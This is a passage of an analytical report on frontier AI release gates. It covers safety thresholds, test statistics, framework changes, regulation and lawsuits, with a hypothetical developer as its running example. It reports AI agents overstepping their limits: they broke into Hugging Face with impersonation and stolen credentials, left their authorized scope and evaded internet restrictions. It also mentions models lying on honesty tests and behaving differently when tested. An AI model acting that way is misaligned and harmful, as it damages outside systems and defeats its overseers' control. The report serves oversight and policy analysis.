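Deciding which models the rules cover is a less obvious problem. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or quantizes a model that was below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means someone has to make a judgement before the first automatic check. Marlow could treat every new digest as covered and let a reviewer sign a waiver, which would at least record who decided that a model needed no new tests.

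### Conditions that need a number

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are similar, and the company places them slightly below its critical levels to leave warning time. Software could compare a score with either kind of threshold, but neither company decides on the score alone. OpenAI's advisory group weighs all the available evidence, and Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold if it concludes a model is still far from the critical level. METR found that two smaller developers, xAI and Magic, rely much more heavily on benchmark scores.

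A threshold that includes a number can still be hard to check. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Before a program could use this figure, people would have to agree on how to measure the gain and on whether automated research plausibly caused it. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

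Test scores are simpler, but the wording of the rule still matters. Suppose Marlow's framework bars Heron-7 from limited access if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a hacking test. Heron-7 succeeds in 12 of 80 trials, an observed rate of 15%, so it passes.

However, 80 trials give only a rough idea of how often Heron-7 would succeed in the long run. A 95% Wilson interval is a range around the observed rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96:

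```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With p = 0.15 and n = 80, the centre is 16.6% and the half-width is 7.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.8% to 24.4%. If the rule compares the upper end with the limit, Heron-7 fails. For the same model and test results, the outcome depends only on which figure the rule uses.

Under the observed-rate rule, a model with a true success rate of 25% would still score below 20%, and pass, in about one 80-trial test out of eight. The upper-end rule is much less likely to pass such a model, but it requires eight or fewer successes. A model with a true rate of 15%, which is within the 20% limit, would meet that requirement only 13% of the time.

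Longer tests reduce this conflict. If Heron-7 succeeded in 39 of 260 trials, its observed rate would still be 15%, but the upper end of the interval would fall to 19.8% and the model would pass under both rules. This supports Tomas's reason for refusing to sign in March, which was that he wanted longer tests of this ability.

Under the observed-rate rule, a manager in a hurry also has no reason to run a longer test. One success in ten trials is an observed rate of 10%, well under the limit, even though the upper end of the interval is about 40%. The upper-end rule seems the better default for a release gate because cutting the test short makes it harder to pass.

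Marlow also has to decide what counts as a trial. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in a November 2026 paper on safety evaluations, recommended failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. Suppose Marlow's testers held 80 conversations of five responses each, and 12 of the conversations contained one bad response. The failure rate is 15% per conversation but 3% (12 of 400) per response.

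The rule must specify the exact test, the number of trials, the scoring method and the figure to compare with the limit. Marlow must fix these before anyone sees the results, or it can choose whichever interpretation passes. Even then, the interval accounts only for chance variation within one test. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

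Anthropic's experience suggests some caution about fixed numbers. The first version of its policy called for a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the next dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) reports that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company replaced the figure with a more general requirement in October 2024. It also argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants.

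These are good reasons not to base a release decision on a score alone. They are weaker reasons not to require a minimum score, because a model that fails is blocked but one that passes still goes to the reviewers. If the minimum is too strict, the company would have to change it openly instead of explaining away one result.

A published goal can be almost specific enough for a gate to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. The company marked the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run from April to September. The goal specified what to compare and a deadline. But Anthropic was to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate",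 and an automated gate would need a formula to decide that.

### Conditions that remain a judgement

OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind asks whether the residual risk is acceptable, and admits its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

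Reviewers cannot answer these questions from a test score. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a given set of safeguards would fail. A developer could still say how sure it needs to be, for example by setting a maximum yearly probability of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Setting a level would help because reviewers would then disagree about an estimate rather than the meaning of "sufficiently", though the estimate would still be a judgement.

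In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Software can check that such a report exists, although it cannot check whether a model has crossed a vague threshold.

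A gate can also make it harder for people to disown their judgements. Marlow could require whoever makes the final decision to sign the digests of the evidence and of the reviewers' recommendation. If the chief executive then overruled the reviewers, the record would contain the recommendation, the chief executive's decision and the evidence behind them.

### When the developer can change the rule

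In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small lapses in following its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The company said the delay had improved the evaluations and posed minimal risk, which is plausible. It then extended the deadline to six months. An automatic check would have flagged the evaluations as late under the old deadline but not under the new one.

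Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, changed much more, dropping the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic had earlier described its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". An earlier version of the policy allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and made a follow-up assessment.

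Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

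Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to skip safeguards would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

The company's main reason is that one developer cannot control the total risk. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the new policy did add the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

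The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing decisions that had cost the company something, including strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model. The blogger thezvi, who relays the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial.

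Both men can be right. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and its record gives some reason to expect restraint. But anyone relying on the policy in 2024 wanted to know what Anthropic would do when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic has since changed its answer. It changed the condition before the condition had forced it to stop, through a procedure it also controls. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

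OpenAI and Google DeepMind can rewrite their frameworks too. OpenAI can lower its safeguards even without rewriting its framework if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Of these conditions, software could check only that the public acknowledgement exists.

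Marlow can make such changes visible by having reviewers sign the digest of the framework version they applied. Nobody could then secretly judge Heron-7 against a later, looser version. Marlow's leadership could still openly adopt the looser version and ask for new signatures, unless someone outside the company had the power to hold Marlow to the old one.

### Where gates acted and where they came too late

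In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. This happened during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, so no release decision was pending. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

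A gate on public release could not have prevented this, and a gate on staff use might not have either. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber ability, but leaves open whether a test involving 1,200 agents counts as deployment. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three outside organizations by its models, also during tests.

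On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Constantin reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when it already had a candidate for the Critical level.

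Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) also describes a hold until 28 August on the company's largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began giving selected organizations access. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

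The release gate worked at least partly here, since the rating led to a narrower release. The condition on development is harder to assess, because outsiders can't tell from a restricted release whether OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards before work on the model continued. They could check this if OpenAI committed to a dated, signed standard and let the training system resume only after that date, but they would also need access to the training records.

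A clearer success came later in September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorized, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (September 2026). The gate stopped the model before it reached the public, but OpenAI had already trained it and was running it internally.

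Another incident that month happened at an earlier stage, during training. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent had contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run, then announced a pause on other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

### Gates before training and internal use

These incidents support placing gates before testing and during training, where the frameworks are weakest. If a Google DeepMind model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, the company must judge the residual risk acceptable before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development. It does require protection for the weights at that stage. It reviews high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems, only for models that cross its AI research or stealth thresholds.

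Anthropic's published rule on internal models mostly requires reporting. If the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime. The company does have a review before internal deployment, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it.

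In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before its frontier training runs could continue. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass to advance to each stage, from research to internal and then external deployment. It also set out protections for each stage, starting with isolating models during research.

A training gate needs a different design from a release gate, because the weights change constantly during training and each saved copy has a new digest. Suppose Marlow is training a successor, Heron-8. Reviewers could first sign a description of the run, including its data, code and computing budget. The run would stop at agreed points, such as after each quarter of the budget, so that Marlow could save the weights, compute their digest and test that version. The program that assigns processors to jobs would resume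 the run only if it found a signed safety case that includes that version's digest.

The safety case might claim that Heron-8 cannot cause serious harm during the next quarter of training because it cannot reach outside machines. Marlow would support this with tests of the isolation and monitoring. OpenAI already plans to choose a metric and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, so part of such a case could become a numerical check. Software could confirm that every test the argument cites exists and met its minimum. A reader would still have to check whether the argument omits a way the model could cause harm, and whether the model might gain a new ability before the next stop.

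Training gates are expensive because processors sit idle while reviewers read. This pushes a company toward fewer stops and shorter documents, but a model can change a great deal between reviews if the stops are far apart. Monitoring adds to the expense, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%.

According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has since moved the start of its next frontier model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027, after raising the safety and security standards it requires before training. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would place the gate at release instead of before training. In both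 accounts, Anthropic set the higher standards and will decide when it has met them.

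## Who can compel a developer to keep its release conditions?

A developer that writes its own release conditions can also relax them, unless someone outside the company has power over it. Governments can punish a company for breaking a promise or lying about it, demand evidence, or block a release. American states and the European Union already punish companies and demand evidence. No American law in force requires official approval before a developer releases a frontier model, although a bill now before Congress would come close.

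### Punishing a broken promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, and how they review test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they followed the framework, though the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

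Suppose Marlow promises in its framework that three of five reviewers will approve every promotion, then releases Heron-7b with no approvals. That violates SB 53 even if Heron-7b harms nobody. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not require any particular number of approvals, so Marlow could have promised less. Marlow can also change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

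New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Developers must register from November 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News (October 2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that rule.

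The European Commission can impose much larger fines. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order to fix a problem.

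All these laws rely on documents that the companies write themselves, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Gallagher, whose group, the Midas Project, campaigns on AI companies' safety policies, thinks this has already happened. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and that this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

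If she is right, California could punish Anthropic for breaking the thinner document but not for openly breaking or abandoning its stricter Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would still run a legal risk if it falsely claimed to have followed the policy, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### Promises that developers allegedly broke

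Gallagher describes three releases that she believes went against the developer's own framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. She argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

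The same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the update safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model before it was announced. Outsiders could not check this because Google had published nothing that identified the exact model.

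The case against xAI is the easiest to follow because the company's rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

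She is an advocate, and at least two of the companies dispute her reading. But the disputes are all about which models or abilities a rule covers. The software gate described earlier would have blocked Grok Code Fast 1 if someone had listed it as a covered model. An attorney general would have to persuade a judge, long after the release, that the rule covered it. Nobody outside these companies could settle the disputes before the models were released.

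Commercial pressure can also affect the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A law that punishes a company for breaking its framework adds to that pressure, because an honest finding of danger triggers the expensive duties.

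### Demanding evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The report acknowledges that California will need a stronger evaluation system and better reporting of serious incidents.

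For now, most of the evidence comes from the developer. Under SB 53, the developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The office therefore sees only what the developer has noticed and chosen to describe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to toughen it.

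The European Commission can require documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model or its source code. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify models, and a developer sued over harm could use the certificate in its defence. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither text lets an auditor block a release.

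A prosecutor can also demand evidence, if the office has people who understand it. In late 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Less than a year later, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, over the July attack on Hugging Face. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, describes a similar demand from a coalition of states.

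Courts may overturn some of the American disclosure laws. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, on free speech grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling broad enough to undermine other transparency laws, even if the company loses. A decision against compelled publication could threaten the duty to publish a framework. It would affect subpoenas less, because they require a company to give evidence to an investigator rather than publish it.

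### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them.

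One of the suit's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, the alleged deception includes OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to enter other people's systems. The alleged unfairness is building highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

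The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The claim is unusual here because it does not depend on any promise by OpenAI. If a court accepts it, a developer could be liable for how it tests a model even if its framework does not address such testing.

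Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, and the state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's $1 million. SB 53 could still support the case, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets lawyers bring in breaches of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. The state may have relied on the older laws because they let a judge order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's enforcement section provides for penalties.

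California is seeking a court order that would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order about testing would apply earlier than any public release gate, and it would bind OpenAI's leadership in a way the company's own framework cannot.

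OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed breaches by its own models, which supports his point about the industry, but that may not help OpenAI in court because the state has to prove only what OpenAI did.

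The two sides disagree most directly about the evidence OpenAI has provided. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says it still lacks details of these incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri denies stonewalling. He told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the company had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one in July.

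An outsider cannot tell who is right, but the dispute shows how long it can take to get evidence by subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK dates it to October. By mid-November, the attorney general was still missing answers and had gone to court. A lawsuit gives him a stronger tool, discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

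As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, including OpenAI, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the July attack. At least eight states had already sued the company, but those suits concern harm to ChatGPT users.

### Stopping a release beforehand

A judge can sometimes act before harm occurs. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development. The groups are asking for much more than a release gate would require, and they have to persuade a court without an attorney general's investigative powers.

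Bonta has unusual legal leverage over OpenAI's internal release gate. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. OpenAI therefore cannot simply abolish the committee, but the committee's members are still inside the company, and the agreement covers no other developer.

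The federal government has so far relied on developers to take part voluntarily. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, notes that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer that declines to take part can still release its model.

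Outsiders know little about how the framework works. The National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, and the order doesn't publicly define the term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch the agency's errors. The administration finalized its testing framework in August but had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News.

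The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. NDTV Profit (September 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. A company that publicly says it follows the accord but does not might face a deception claim under state law, though again only after it had broken its commitments.

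Two proposals would give the government a way to stop a release. One is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Before first releasing a covered model, and again after substantial modifications, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations.

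The other proposal is a draft law that Anthropic has presented to members of Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No federal agency could halt a model on its own, according to Business Today, which relays Politico's account of the draft.

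Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission an equivalent power. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled, though a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft bill | EU AI Act |
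|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force | Introduced in Congress | Draft | In force |
| Must the developer give access? | No | Yes, before release | Yes, to registered evaluators | Yes, when the Commission requires it |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody | The NSA, through its recommendations | A federal judge | The Commission |
| Ground for stopping it | None | Dangerous cyber or weapons abilities | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control | Serious concern about systemic risk, or breach of the rules |
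| What happens if nobody acts? | The developer can release | The developer can release after the review period | The developer can release | The developer can release |

In every column, the developer can release the model if no one objects. Marlow's own policy check, by contrast, blocks Heron-7 from loading until the approvals arrive.

### Mandatory review or voluntary testing

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. The administration has rejected calls for more oversight, and Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Much depends on whether the government could review models quickly and competently, and whether people could trust it to do so fairly.

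The American AI Security Act sets a 30-day review, which can be extended once by another 30 days. If Marlow handed over Heron-7 on 20 March, the review would end by 19 April, or by 19 May with the extension. Thirty days is not excessive for the field, since the evaluators' standard mentioned earlier often calls for 20 business days or more. If the NSA had not finished by the deadline, Marlow could go ahead.

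That rule protects developers from an agency that stalls, but it also makes the gate depend on the agency's staffing. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, and the agency can complete one review a month. After six months, the agency will have reviewed six of the fifteen models, and the other nine will either be waiting in a queue or have been released unreviewed. A better rule might keep a model at limited access until its review is complete, and let the developer ask a judge to end an unreasonable delay. The developer would lose some revenue, but the public would not be exposed to a dangerous model just because the agency was understaffed.

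The body that already tests models is short of resources. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Neither is a regulator. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. The Associated Press also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. The NSA has far more resources, but reviewing every new frontier model would be a new kind of work for it.

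The main argument for letting developers lead is that they know their own models best. Gottheimer counters that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearances matter a great deal for weapons-related tests. But the science of testing is unsettled, whoever does it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A government reviewer would therefore have to rely on judgement, as the developers' own committees do.

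Several proposals would separate the people who set the standard from the people who apply it. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors under the executive order, and government agencies to make the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers' money. Gallagher points to accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but a specialist board could revise its standards several times a year.

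Political independence is the weakest part of the case for mandatory federal review. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money, and both could be right. The center cannot block a release today, so political interference can only distort what the public learns. If the NSA could hold up a release, an administration could use reviews to reward one developer or punish another, and this would be hard to prove because the tests are secret.

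Anthropic's draft deals with this danger by requiring a judge's order. A judge in open court is harder to pressure than an agency official, and would have to give reasons. But the government would have to show, before a model had done anything, that an enormous harm was both foreseeable and imminent. Business Today observes that none of this year's incidents caused losses on that scale. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. California would lose parts of SB 53 in exchange for a federal power that the government might rarely be able to use, a trade that would suit a developer like Anthropic.

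Voluntary testing avoids these problems because it gives the government no power to misuse, but it depends entirely on the developer's cooperation. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. A developer is most likely to do this when the results threaten a release it badly wants.

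Penalties large enough to deter could make up for the lack of a veto, but the American ones are too small. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company takes in about every eight minutes at that rate. If a new model would raise its revenue by 2%, delaying the release by a month to finish the safety tests would cost about $108 million. That is more than a hundred times the maximum penalty for skipping the tests, so a company that cared only about money would skip them.

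The penalties in California's suit are smaller still, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, and the demand to give up profits has no fixed limit. The EU's maximum is much larger, at 3% of the previous year's turnover. Three percent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, but the company is growing so fast that its turnover for the previous year is much lower.

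Mandatory review before release would also have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing and prompted much of this activity. The executive order, the American AI Security Act and most European duties apply when a developer shares a model or puts it on the market. California's nuisance claim is the only measure discussed here that directly targets unsafe testing, and a judge may take years to decide it.

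## What can outside assessors verify inside the company?

Regulators and courts mostly see what a developer sends them, but an assessor working inside the company can read the original records and question the people who made them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded assessors, independent evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems, records and staff. With enough access, these assessors can learn a lot about whether the right people approved a release and whether their evidence was sound. Under the terms announced so far, they can publish findings and complain to senior people, but they can't stop a release.

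### Reviewing one release decision

In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research group GovAI, argues that such reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and can reassure staff and outsiders. The reviews also cost money, may expose sensitive information and can damage the company's reputation.

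Suppose Marlow asks an auditor, Nadia, to review the promotion of Heron-7 to limited access. She first checks that the signatures of Ines, Priya and Lena in the approval records match keys that were on the reviewer list on 25 March, when the server loaded the model, because today's list may name different people. She also computes the digest of the file on the server herself instead of copying it from the registry.

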